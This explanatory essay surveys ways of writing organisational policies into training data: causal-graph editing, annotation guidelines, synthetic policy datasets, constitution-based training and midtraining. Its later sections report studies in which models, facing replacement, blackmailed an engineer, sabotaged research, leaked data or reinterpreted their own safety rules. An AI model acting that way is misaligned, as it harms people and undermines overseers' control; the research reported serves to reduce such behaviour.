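These ratings measure less than their names suggest. One accountability question asked whether the system or the user's own input deserved the credit or blame for the result. A high score means that people felt responsible, not that anyone could hold them to account. Trust is also an awkward measure of success. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that people who understood a model better trusted it less, apparently because they noticed its bias.

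Most of the ten users liked the graph, but others might not. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports interviews about a different fairness tool, in which three participants opened the causal graph and one found it intuitive. Both studies are too small to show how well a hiring manager would cope with such a graph.

### Would Jane's edit deliver the policy?

Ghai and Mueller write that strengthening the experience arrow "will ensure that the debiased data inherits this policy". Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that a model trained on data with this kind of edit is "likely" to reflect it. Ghai's doctoral dissertation (2023), *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, repeats the stronger wording and doesn't report a trial of the experience policy either.

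Jane's edit could plausibly have an effect in the right direction. The arrow she changed ends in Job, so a model trained on the new table should learn the steeper link between experience and hiring and apply it to real applicants. In this respect her edit is sounder than deleting Gender → Major, because that deletion changes the applicants in the table but not the link from Major to Job.

The trouble is that the size of the effect depends on the company's old preference, because the slider sets a percentage of it. If a year of experience used to add 0.1 to the score, strengthening the arrow by 35 per cent adds 0.28 to the difference in score between 2 and 10 years of experience. If a year used to add 0.01, the same setting adds 0.028. If the company had ignored experience altogether, no setting would have any effect, and if it had preferred novices, strengthening the arrow would make it prefer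 them more. The slider also stops at double the old influence, which may fall short of the "much higher work experience" that Jane's company wants.

The tool doesn't translate a hiring standard into a slider setting. A manager is likely to say "at least five years" or "half of new hires should be senior", and Jane would have to find the matching percentage by trial and error. People are not good at guessing such numbers. In another study in the dissertation, Ghai showed crowd workers how much weight an income model gave to each attribute and asked for comments. The most common kind of comment, with 81 examples, was a request to change a weight, typically worded like "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Ghai concluded that lay people may struggle to give an exact correction, and that they need to see quickly what a rough one does.

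Small edits may have no noticeable effect, because D-BIAS introduces some modelling error whenever it regenerates a column. Ghai and Mueller warn that this error can mask a change of, say, 5 per cent, which in the example above would move the difference from 0.80 to 0.84.

The tool's accuracy figure wouldn't help Jane notice, because it measures agreement with the old decisions, as Kamiran and Calders's figure does. It counts an error whenever the new model selects an experienced applicant whom the recruiters rejected, so a model that didn't follow the new policy at all could get the best score.

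Jane could easily run a better test. She could train one model on the original table and another on the edited table, have each pick 200 people from the same pool of real applicants, and compare how much experience the two groups have. Repeating this at several slider settings would show her how each setting affects the experience of the people picked.

### The same slider used for harm

Ghai and Mueller measured what happens when a user strengthens arrows, but only to show how somebody could misuse the tool. In the hiring data, they doubled the strength of Gender → Job and Gender → Major, and the gap between men's and women's chances of getting the job widened from 11 percentage points to 27. In the census data, they doubled the influence of gender on marital status and of marital status on income. The share of women earning over $50,000 fell from 12 to 1 per cent, the share of men rose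 to 38 per cent, and the gap widened from 19 points to 37.

These are also the best evidence that Jane's edit would have an effect, because they show that strengthening an arrow can change the labels a great deal, at least at the top of the scale.

Two of the ten participants worried that a biased user could misuse the tool. Ghai and Mueller agree, and add that a user can also do harm by leaving an unfair arrow unchanged. They say that organisations should choose the user "responsibly", and that the tool's log of edits makes it possible to hold that person to account. The log may deter a user who expects a colleague to read it, but it does little about a user who sincerely believes that an unfair arrow is fair, or about an organisation that wants the biased result.

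### Sharing the controls

In *FairPlay*, Behzad, Singh and colleagues (2025), including Mueller, responded to the single-user problem by turning D-BIAS into a game for five players, who represent an employer, a manager, coworkers, a union and a hiring agency. Each player chooses the kinds of applicant they want hired, and they take turns moving the sliders. After every move, charts show how many people from each group now get the job and how each player's score has changed. The game ends only when all five accept the result.

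Four groups played the game with the invented hiring data, and all reached agreement after two to five rounds. Accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.69 in one game and to 0.63 in the other three. Most players had links to a computer science department, and in three of the games the researchers had assigned the players' preferences. Behzad and colleagues acknowledge that people with real interests at stake might compromise less.

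The players also differed in what they thought a slider was for. Some moved it, watched the charts and moved it again until their group did well. Others weakened every arrow from age, race or gender on principle and paid little attention to the results. An organisation with a numerical target needs the first approach, while one that objects to a particular influence may only need the second.

Behzad and colleagues come closest to providing the translation Jane lacks. They plotted how many jobs each gender gains or loses across the full range of the Gender → Job slider, with the rest of the graph held fixed. One gender's gains always equal the other's losses. They published no such plot for experience. In three of the four games, applicants with little experience ended up worse off than at least one player wanted, but those games didn't test strengthening the experience arrow, because the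 players had weakened nearly every arrow.

### Stating the target directly

Other researchers have dropped the slider and let the data's owner write down the result. In *CuTS* (Vero, Balunović and Vechev, 2023), the owner writes a short program of rules for an artificial table. One rule might forbid anyone under 25 from having a doctorate, and another might require men and women to have the same average age. The system first trains a generator to imitate the real table. It then trains the generator further to minimise

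mismatch with the real table + Σ λ × (breach of each rule)

where λ sets how much each rule matters. In this form, Jane could presumably ask for successful applicants to average four more years' experience than unsuccessful ones. That is a standard that a manager could recognise and check. She would still have to choose λ, and a rule that enters as a penalty can give way to the other terms. The approach also brings back the custom objective that editing the data was supposed to avoid, although it now belongs to the generator, and whoever trains the final model can still use a standard method.

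On the census data, Vero and colleagues reduced the gender gap to 1 point, half that of the best earlier method, with 2.3 per cent higher accuracy. They also tested a business goal unrelated to fairness. A drug company might want to share artificial patient records without revealing which diseases it is working on. CuTS obscured the pattern of patients' conditions, and accuracy fell by about 1 per cent.

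In *Creation begins with understanding*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a language model a summary of how a table's columns relate, but not the records themselves. The model writes a Python program that generates an artificial table, and a person can then edit the program line by line. In a census example, the researchers removed sex from the lines that generate occupation and adjusted the chance of a high income separately for men and women. The income gap fell from 16.3 to 8.1 points, and the table remained about as realistic as before. An "if" statement could also express "at least five years' experience" exactly, which no slider can. But the person editing has to be able to read code, and Li and colleagues say that studies still need to establish whether practitioners can reliably understand and modify these programs.

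### What cutting an arrow costs

Golob and colleagues ran the broadest test of causal editing. They started from DECAF, a 2021 generator that deletes an arrow much as D-BIAS does, by replacing the person's own value with a random one. To see whether the method would work in other generators, they tried it in ten, from four families, over 2,640 runs on the census and COMPAS data. One version of the method cuts every route from the protected attribute to the outcome. A selective version spares routes through attributes that the user has declared legitimate, such as education.

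In these census results, the gap is measured in percentage points on predictions about real people. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Type of generator | Gap: no cut | Gap: selective cut | Gap: all routes cut | AUC: no cut | AUC: selective cut | AUC: all routes cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from counts of column pairs | 21.0 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.640 |
| Adversarial networks (including DECAF) | 16.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.770 | 0.612 | 0.535 |
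| Diffusion models | 15.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.805 | 0.622 | 0.493 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables | 20.0 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 0.846 | 0.655 | 0.489 |

The method carries over, since the gap shrank in every family. On COMPAS, the cuts removed a smaller share of the gap, as in D-BIAS. The first family lost the least accuracy for each arrow cut because it leaves out the unwanted link before training. The other three cut the link after training, so the generator has to fill in combinations of values that were absent from its training data.

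In the last two rows, though, cutting every route produced a table from which a model could learn almost nothing about income, and a model that guesses will treat men and women alike. Golob and colleagues therefore checked how much of the improvement came from lost accuracy alone. In a larger study of eleven datasets, they scrambled labels at random until the model's AUC had fallen as much as it did after the cut. With TabPFN, scrambling narrowed the gap by 98 per cent as much as cutting every route did, and by 82 per cent as much as the selective cut did. For diffusion models, the figures were 96 and 75 per cent.

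So when the gap and the accuracy fall together, most of the gain may come from blurring the data. Ghai and Mueller ran no such check, so blurring may explain most of their census result, where accuracy fell by 7 points. Their hiring result is harder to explain this way, because the F1 score didn't fall. Blurring wouldn't help Jane, because random labels can bring two groups closer together but can't train a model to give more weight to experience.

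## Turning written rules into labels and examples

Relabelling, reweighting and causal editing all start from a table that already has labels. Many policies concern material that has none, such as social media posts, photographs or chatbot conversations, so somebody has to label each item first. An organisation can put its policy into the data at this earlier stage, through its instructions to the labellers, also called annotators. More recently, organisations have given much of this work to language models, which can turn a policy document into thousands of training examples.

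### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish two ways to instruct labellers. In prescriptive labelling, people apply a rule someone else has written, regardless of their own opinion. In descriptive labelling, they give their own judgement of the item. A researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that the creators of most datasets on subjective questions didn't choose either approach, so the labels mix the intended rule with the labellers' own opinions.

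To show the difference, the researchers split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

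Fleiss' kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would give and 1 means perfect agreement. The first group's 74 per cent agreement is a poor result because, given how often the group used each label, two of its members would have agreed on about 67 per cent of the posts by chance.

In the middle row, people who were told to follow criteria and given a short definition agreed no more than people who were asked for their feelings. A one-sentence policy could have the same problem. If Jane's company asked recruiters to label old applications by whether the person had "much more work experience", the labels would probably reflect the recruiters' own ideas of experience. Usable guidelines would have to specify whether internships, part-time work and unrelated jobs count. Real guidelines can get very long. In 2021, a whistleblower revealed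 that Facebook's moderators used guidelines that were 300 pages long.

The experiment measured agreement, not whether the labels matched what the guideline writers meant, and twenty people can misread a sentence in the same way. But written guidelines have two advantages over a relabelled table. When labellers disagree, the organisation learns that somebody misapplied the rule or that the rule doesn't settle the case, and it can fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them, whereas the table doesn't show which answers changed or why.

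### Judging a fact and judging a violation

Most written rules depend on facts. If a block of flats bans large dogs, somebody has to decide whether a particular dog is large. One option is to ask labellers only about the dog's size and let a program apply the ban. These labels seem more objective, and the landlord can reuse them if the rule changes. But *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this method flags more violations than asking people directly whether the rule was broken.

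They invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a pet code for a block of flats and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people recruited online labelled each item in each of two conditions:

- In the factual condition, people never saw the rule. They answered yes or no to whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers recorded a violation if any answer was yes.
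- In the normative condition, people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their decision.

The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was higher in the factual condition for all four codes, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Verdicts differed significantly between the two conditions on 3.5 per cent of the comments and 37.8 per cent of the meals, rising to 63 per cent for meals on which the factual labellers were divided.

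A significant gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told people the setting before asking them the factual questions. They added this third condition because the normative group's greater knowledge of the setting could have explained the gap. Skin exposure that looks normal at a party, for example, may look high in an office. Their explanation is that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation, because a wrong accusation is more likely to hurt someone than a wrong description. The experiment didn't test that idea directly, but it fits the finding that people tended to label close calls "no violation".

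The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. For every code, the model trained on factual labels was less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it did when they corrupted 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarded 50 to 95 per cent of the data. On the forum comments, switching to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model raised it by 2.1 per cent. Results for the comments varied a good deal between runs.

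Part of this result follows from the test, since a model will usually do best on the kind of label it learned from. The direction of the errors is more informative, because it shows that the wording of a question can make a policy harsher without anyone deciding it should be. Some organisations may want the harsher version. For example, a factory that requires protective helmets might not want its labellers to give anyone the benefit of the doubt. But a company that wants a model to judge as its moderators do should ask its labellers about violations.

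Detailed guidelines don't remove this problem. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that both of Röttger's kinds of labelling are factual in their sense, because annotators judge whether a post is hateful, not whether it breaks the platform's rules and should face the consequences. A company could therefore have excellent guidelines and 94 per cent agreement and still train a model that is stricter than its own staff.

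### Whose categories the labels carry

The people who write the instructions also choose the categories, and the labellers rarely have a say in them. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers.

One client of the Sofia company wanted photographs of people labelled to train a face recognition model for mobile phones. Its emailed instructions listed two sexes, a few age bands and seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no separate category for people from the Middle East, though about 98 per cent of the company's workers were refugees from that region. Yet the annotator who managed the project found the work easy and said that nobody had asked him a question about it.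 The company's founder said that unsure staff would ask the client and "obey everything that they say".

In Buenos Aires, a potential client gave the team camera footage from a petrol station and let it create its own vehicle categories. The team settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then struggled to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a category. Although the team was free to set its own policy, it was looking for someone else's to apply. Several members worried that they didn't know what the client expected, and the quality analyst said they were trying to guess what the client would value most.

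Miceli and colleagues describe this as an imposition of meaning by whoever pays. In one sense, prescriptive labelling requires this, since a content policy would be useless if each labeller could amend it. But labellers are often the first to see a case that the categories don't fit, and these workplaces gave them little reason to mention it. Doubts went from annotator to reviewer to team leader to quality analyst to client, and the answer came back as an instruction, with no record of who had made the decision or why.

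Working conditions add to the pressure. The Buenos Aires annotators earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum at the time. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) draws on 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents from an Argentine company and from online platforms whose workers were in Venezuela. Some of the documents threatened workers with bans or loss of payment if their work didn't meet the requester's definition of accuracy. High agreement among annotators may therefore mean that the rule is clear, or only that they can't risk questioning it. Both studies cover a few workplaces in depth, so they can't show how common such pressure is.

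Better records would help with part of the problem. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing that information with every label. If the organisation later changed a guideline, it could then find and redo only the labels that depended on it. Miceli and colleagues would also record whose product the labels serve, who chose the categories and who settled disagreements.

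### From a policy document to a training set

For a chatbot, the "label" is usually a whole answer. The model learns from pairs of a question and a good reply in a stage called fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that has already learned general language from a large amount of text. OpenAI's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) was an early demonstration that a few such pairs could teach a model a policy. It used only 80 examples to change the behaviour of GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time.

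The researchers chose eight sensitive topics and wrote down a position on each. For example, their position on human characteristics was that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects such as history and technology and 10 on topics where the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" A professional writer wrote the answers, each between 40 and 340 words long, and the researchers checked them against the positions. After fine-tuning, they tested the model, looked for weak spots, added examples and trained it again.

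Human raters, who didn't know which model had written which text, found that the fine-tuned models' answers matched the positions better than the original models' answers did. The effect was greater in larger models, and general abilities mostly stayed within 1 per cent of the original. A control model, fine-tuned on 100 well-written passages from books and Wikipedia, improved much less on an automatic measure of toxic language, so most of that improvement came from the content of the examples and not just their writing quality.

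The same tests revealed some associations nobody had asked for. The original large model's most typical word for Muslims referred to Islamism, while the fine-tuned model's was "Heterosexual". For Jewish people, the fine-tuned models replaced derogatory words with a new stereotype, "Intelligence". The researchers could use the written positions to judge which answers were good, but not to predict which new associations 80 answers would produce.

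IBM's Granite.Trust policy tools automate the same route, with language models doing the writing and much of the checking. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, published in August, begin with a fixed format for a policy. For each risk, staff list what a reply cannot contain and what it may contain. One sample policy is for a tourist chatbot in a place that prohibits alcohol. Its replies cannot contain any information about alcoholic drinks or recommendations for bars, but may politely explain that the subject is unavailable and suggest other drinks. The software turns this into training data in five stages:

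1. A language model reads the policy and a few sample questions, and writes new questions that invite a forbidden reply. It might produce a request for wine bars near a hotel.
2. A program removes questions that are nearly the same as others.
3. A second model, Granite Guardian, checks each question against the policy and keeps only those that really do ask for something forbidden.
4. A language model answers each remaining question, using the list of permitted content as a guide. Here it might decline to discuss wine and suggest a juice bar.
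5. Granite Guardian checks the answers and discards any that break the policy.

The process repeats until there are enough pairs for fine-tuning. In a country where adults are allowed to drink alcohol, the company would write a different policy and run the same five stages.

The sample questions in the first stage deserve as much care as the rule. In *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision*, Mittal, Gupta and colleagues (2023) gave a Google language model a written policy on toxic comments and a few labelled examples. It flagged 1,441 of 5,000 comments. When they added an extreme example of a toxic comment, it flagged only 1,166. The model apparently took the examples as typical of what the policy meant by toxic, so with a more extreme set it flagged fewer of the milder comments. It read the examples in its prompt and was not trained on them, but a model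 that writes training questions reads its samples in the same way.

Granite Guardian does the checks in stages three and five, so if it misunderstands the policy, it will make the same mistake about the questions and the answers, and the finished data will look consistent. The third stage also throws out harmless questions, so every remaining pair shows the model declining something. A tourist chatbot trained only on these pairs would have no examples of permitted questions close to the banned topic, such as one about a museum in an old brewery. An organisation would need to add such examples to teach the model where the ban ends.

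Baracaldo and colleagues mainly tested whether people could work with the format. Five specialists in law, security and AI debated 102 draft policies, and a sixth person, who had real authority over such matters, approved or rejected the results. Merging duplicates and regrouping the risks reduced the 102 drafts to 80. In a second trial, three legal experts wrote a policy from scratch and copied the files into Word to edit them. Both trials are good evidence that lawyers can read and correct the rules before they become data, which was much less certain for the causal graph in D-BIAS. The evidence about the trained models is thin, because the paper states that training succeeded but gives no figures.

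Some goals are too vague for a list of forbidden and permitted content. In *ADE*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wanted a tutoring model to guide pupils' values, support them emotionally and encourage creativity. They had a language model write 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, then improve them in rounds. In each round, some instances of the model criticised an answer, others proposed a cautious and a bold revision, and a final check kept the old answer unless a revision was clearly better. After four rounds, three human experts compared old and new answers to 300 questions and preferred the new ones 66 per cent of the time. Training on the revised data helped less with creativity than with the other two goals, perhaps because a better answer is hardest to define for that goal.

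### A constitution as a source of examples

The AI company Anthropic has built a training method around a policy document. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the previous constitution relied more on explicit principles and less on judging each situation. The new one gives reasons at length, because Anthropic expects explained intentions to produce good values more reliably. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always match the document.

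*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a document can become training examples. The researchers were trying to fix a fault seen in Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In fictional tests, the model worked as an agent that could reach its goal or avoid replacement by doing something unethical, and it did so in 22 per cent of runs. The unethical options included blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

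They first tried training on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar situations in which the model behaved well, but this only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. They then regenerated the replies with extra instructions encouraging the model to discuss its ethics and values, and deleted those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more data.

The most efficient dataset, which didn't resemble the test at all, shows users facing ethical dilemmas and Claude giving them advice. To make it, the researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent a difficult situation for each, draft the user's message and improve the draft. Claude then wrote a reply under instructions to follow the constitution, reread the whole exchange next to the relevant section, and rewrote the reply to match that section more closely. Three million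 tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like transcripts.

The final rewrite accounted for most of the reduction in misbehaviour. When the researchers left it out, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent, whereas leaving out the step that improves the user's message raised it only to 2 per cent. This suggests that the constitution has little effect as a general background instruction, and much more when each example is compared with the passage that applies to it. The equivalent for human labellers would be a reviewer who checks each example against the relevant part of the guideline.

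A company can also publish such a document without training on it. In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. THE Journal reported that month, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then, no behavior of Microsoft's models can be attributed to the code.

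### Cases that the documents do not mention

No set of examples covers every situation, so a policy taught through training data works only as well as the model generalizes to new cases. Several experiments in 2026 tried to improve this generalization by training the model on articles, reports and stories about the policy before training it on any examples of the desired behaviour.

The clearest commercial result comes from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform that needs to detect fraudulent and otherwise risky accounts. In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite each of about a hundred company policies in five genres for four kinds of reader, including a moderator and a user appealing a penalty. They also generated worked decisions that went from an account's features to the relevant clause and then to a verdict. All the models below were then trained on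 the same 40,989 labelled accounts. The score is the share of risky accounts a model catches when the cut-off is set so that 95 per cent of the accounts it flags are risky.

| Reading before the labelled accounts | Risky accounts caught |
|---|---|
| None | 56.2% |
| Fraud cases and general text, without the policies | 55.7% |
| Rewritten policies | 64.6% |
| Worked decisions citing the policies | 69.5% |
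| Rewritten policies, fraud cases and general text | 70.6% |
| Everything | 71.3% |

Training on general text about fraud produced no gain, so the gain must come from the content of the policies. The gain appears only among the accounts about which the model was most confident. Overall accuracy was about the same with policy training as without it (83.5 and 84.0 per cent), and at the same strict setting the model trained on the policies cleared fewer innocent accounts. Training did not replace the written policy. All the models were also given the policy when they judged an account, and trimming 13 per cent of the instructions cut the best score from 71.3 to 66.9 per cent. The test accounts came from the same platform and fell under the same policies, so the experiment shows better application of known rules but doesn't test how a model would extend them.

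*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model extends narrow examples to other subjects. The researchers first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical examples of the preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions in politics. The examples alone couldn't have caused this difference, since they were the same for both copies, but the documents had a weaker effect without them.

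*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) adapts the method and describes how the documents are generated. Claude Opus 4.6 splits the policy into a few broad topics that together cover it. It then divides these into smaller topics and specific statements about the model's character, which form the basis of the documents. Another model filters the results, leaving 25 million tokens for training.

Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use. They wrote guidance on self-preservation, including reasons why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and trained two larger models on documents about that guidance and then on ordinary one-question chats. In the test, each model was in charge of a company's email, discovered that it might be replaced, and had a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. Harmful behaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the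 other. Training on chats that included the model's reasoning, without the documents, reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent respectively, though with many more of these chats one of the models did as well as it had with the documents. The email setting was new to the models, but the guidance had already covered self-preservation at length.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a policy document containing the same five rules. The first stated the rules plainly, the second added the reasons behind them, and the third instead added many detailed sub-rules, making it as long as the second. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but their effects differed more on what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In one of the two models tested, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the plain rules, 12 per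 cent with sub-rules and 2 per cent with reasons. The corresponding rates for the other model were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a much less encouraging result. Researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 fictional documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well, a second on documents in which the systems behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics and coding. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. In more realistic conversations, the "good" and "bad" copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

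The experiments differ in ways that might explain the conflict. OpenAI's documents were stories about AI systems in certain situations, while those of Li and colleagues explained a set of principles. More importantly, Li and colleagues followed the documents with examples of the desired behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor examples alone came close to the effect of using both. The experiment by Kutasov and colleagues falls in between. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, followed only by general chat examples, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, and they report that such gains lasted through later training. At present, the documents look useful when added to examples but unreliable as a substitute for them.

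Documents can also carry a policy without stating it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes 2,500 artificial documents meant to make a model more compassionate towards animals. They consistently show considerate approaches leading to greater efficiency, innovation and sustainability, without any instruction to care about animals. The aim was to stop the model from merely repeating phrases, but the method encodes a claim about the world along with the value. Kindness to animals is sometimes expensive, and a model that has learned otherwise might give a farmer bad financial advice. An outsider would also find it hard to identify the policy by reading the documents, so the method gives up the main advantage of written guidelines.

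### Taking material out

An organisation can also try to prevent a behaviour by removing the material that would teach it. In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model released that month. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still above the previous model's 33 per cent.

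Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Some relevant material may have slipped through the filter. But hacking also depends on understanding how software works and where it breaks, which a model can learn from ordinary programming data, and no company selling a coding model would remove that data. Deleting the sex column from the census data failed for the same reason. We can't tell from the score how much of the remaining skill came from each source.

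Removing material from the training data also doesn't teach a model to refuse requests. A model trained on nothing about cyberattacks will still try to help with one, using what it knows. Fine-tuning on refusals changes which requests the model will fulfill but leaves its knowledge in place. Removal has one advantage for models that anyone can download, because missing knowledge is harder to restore than refusals are to undo. Further fine-tuning can undo refusals, a known problem that Baracaldo and colleagues also mention, but someone who has the missing material can restore the knowledge too. The weights of one such model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are the numbers that make up the model, have been public since November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* of December 2026.

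There is less reason to expect much from removing bad examples of behaviour than from removing dangerous knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude learned some of its misbehaviour from science fiction about hostile machines, but they added better stories and left the old ones in. OpenAI came close to testing removal when it trained a model on 230,000 extra documents about AI systems behaving badly. After later training in mathematics and coding, the model behaved no worse as an agent than a copy that had never seen those documents.

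## Dataset, custom objective or decision rule

Jane could have written a custom objective or changed the cut-off, but Ghai and Mueller suggest that she change the table. They don't argue for this at length. The best case for it has four premises:

1. The company can state its goal by saying how past cases should have ended.
2. A standard model trained on those cases will learn the goal.
3. Staff can inspect records more easily than a formula.
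4. Once the data contain the policy, they can serve any model.

Each of these is partly true, and the exceptions help to show when another method is better.

### Testing the premises

Recruiters who couldn't write a formula for a good hire can often read a file and say whether the applicant should have got the job. Past cases are therefore a natural place to state a policy. But the recruiters have to relabel a great many files, because if they change only the obvious cases, the model will learn the old preferences from the rest. Some goals, such as "interview 200 people", also don't describe single cases. A defender of the dataset can reply that it needn't hold the whole policy, since the labels can identify good candidates while a decision rule sets how many to interview.

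Whether a standard model learns the goal depends on the model and the edit. In a nearest-neighbour model, the surrounding labels can outvote a flipped one, and resampling helped in only two of the four projects that Lamba and colleagues studied. But custom objectives can also be hard to train. A rule about hiring rates depends on a count of yes-or-no decisions, which jumps as training adjusts the model, so engineers have to replace the count with a smooth approximation. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, point out that such an approximation can be almost flat over large regions, which gives training little information about how to adjust the model. They also cite evidence that training with built-in constraints can be unstable. Whichever method the company chooses, it has to test the trained model.

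Any manager can read an applicant's row in the dataset, and the people who tried D-BIAS liked having a say in the data. But reading rows doesn't reveal the policy behind them, which is why Bandi and Bertsimas needed a decision tree to describe the labels they had flipped. A cut-off is easier to inspect because it is a single number. The organisation can keep the written rule behind the labels and a log of the changes, but staff would then be inspecting those documents instead of the table, and the organisation could document a cut-off just as clearly.

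An edited table can serve any model in the sense that almost any software can load it, while a custom objective works only where the software accepts one. However, the edited table encodes a single policy, so if the company changes that policy, it has to edit the table again and retrain every model. An unedited table with a separate decision rule can serve many policies. The better choice therefore depends partly on whether the company replaces its models more often than its policies.

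### One preference in three places

For one common kind of policy, all three methods give the same result in theory. Suppose Jane's company decides that missing a suitable applicant is four times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one. A model estimates the probability q that an applicant is suitable.

The company could put this preference in the decision rule. Turning the applicant away has an expected cost of 4q, and interviewing her has an expected cost of 1 − q. Interviewing is the better choice when 4q is at least 1 − q, which means when q is at least 0.2. In general,

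cut-off = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The company could instead put it in the dataset by making every suitable applicant count four times. A model trained on the weighted table reports a higher score:

reported score = 4q / (4q + 1 − q)

An applicant with a true probability of 0.3 gets a reported score of 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63. She passes both the usual cut-off of 0.5 on the reported score and the cut-off of 0.2 on the unweighted score. A true probability of 0.2 becomes a reported score of exactly 0.5, so both rules accept the same applicants.

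Finally, the company could write a custom objective:

loss = −[4y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

This is the standard loss with the term for suitable applicants multiplied by 4. Training on the weighted table also multiplies that term by 4, so weighting the cases is the same operation as weighting the loss.

The preference can also be written into the labels. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1999 method called MetaCost, which trains a first model, relabels the training cases using the cost-based cut-off, and trains a final model on the new labels. A rejected applicant with a probability of 0.3 would be relabelled "yes". Changing the costs requires retraining the final model.

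Weights are easier to undo than labels. Someone who knows that the ratio was 4 to 1 can divide the odds behind a reported score by four. For example, a score of 0.63 means odds of about 1.71. Dividing by four gives odds of 0.43, which correspond to the original probability of 0.3.

By the same formula, the weights raise every applicant's score but don't change the order of applicants. If the company interviews the 200 people with the highest scores, it should therefore pick the same 200 with or without the weights. Weights that differ between groups, like those of Kamiran and Calders, can change the order.

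### Turning a fairness rule into case weights

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to turn a rule about groups into penalties for individual decisions. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, 30 of 60 were hired in group A and 10 of 40 in group B. If the trained model accepts too few people from B, the method raises the penalty for accepting each applicant from A and lowers it for each applicant from B. It then retrains the model, and repeats these steps until the gap between the groups is small enough.

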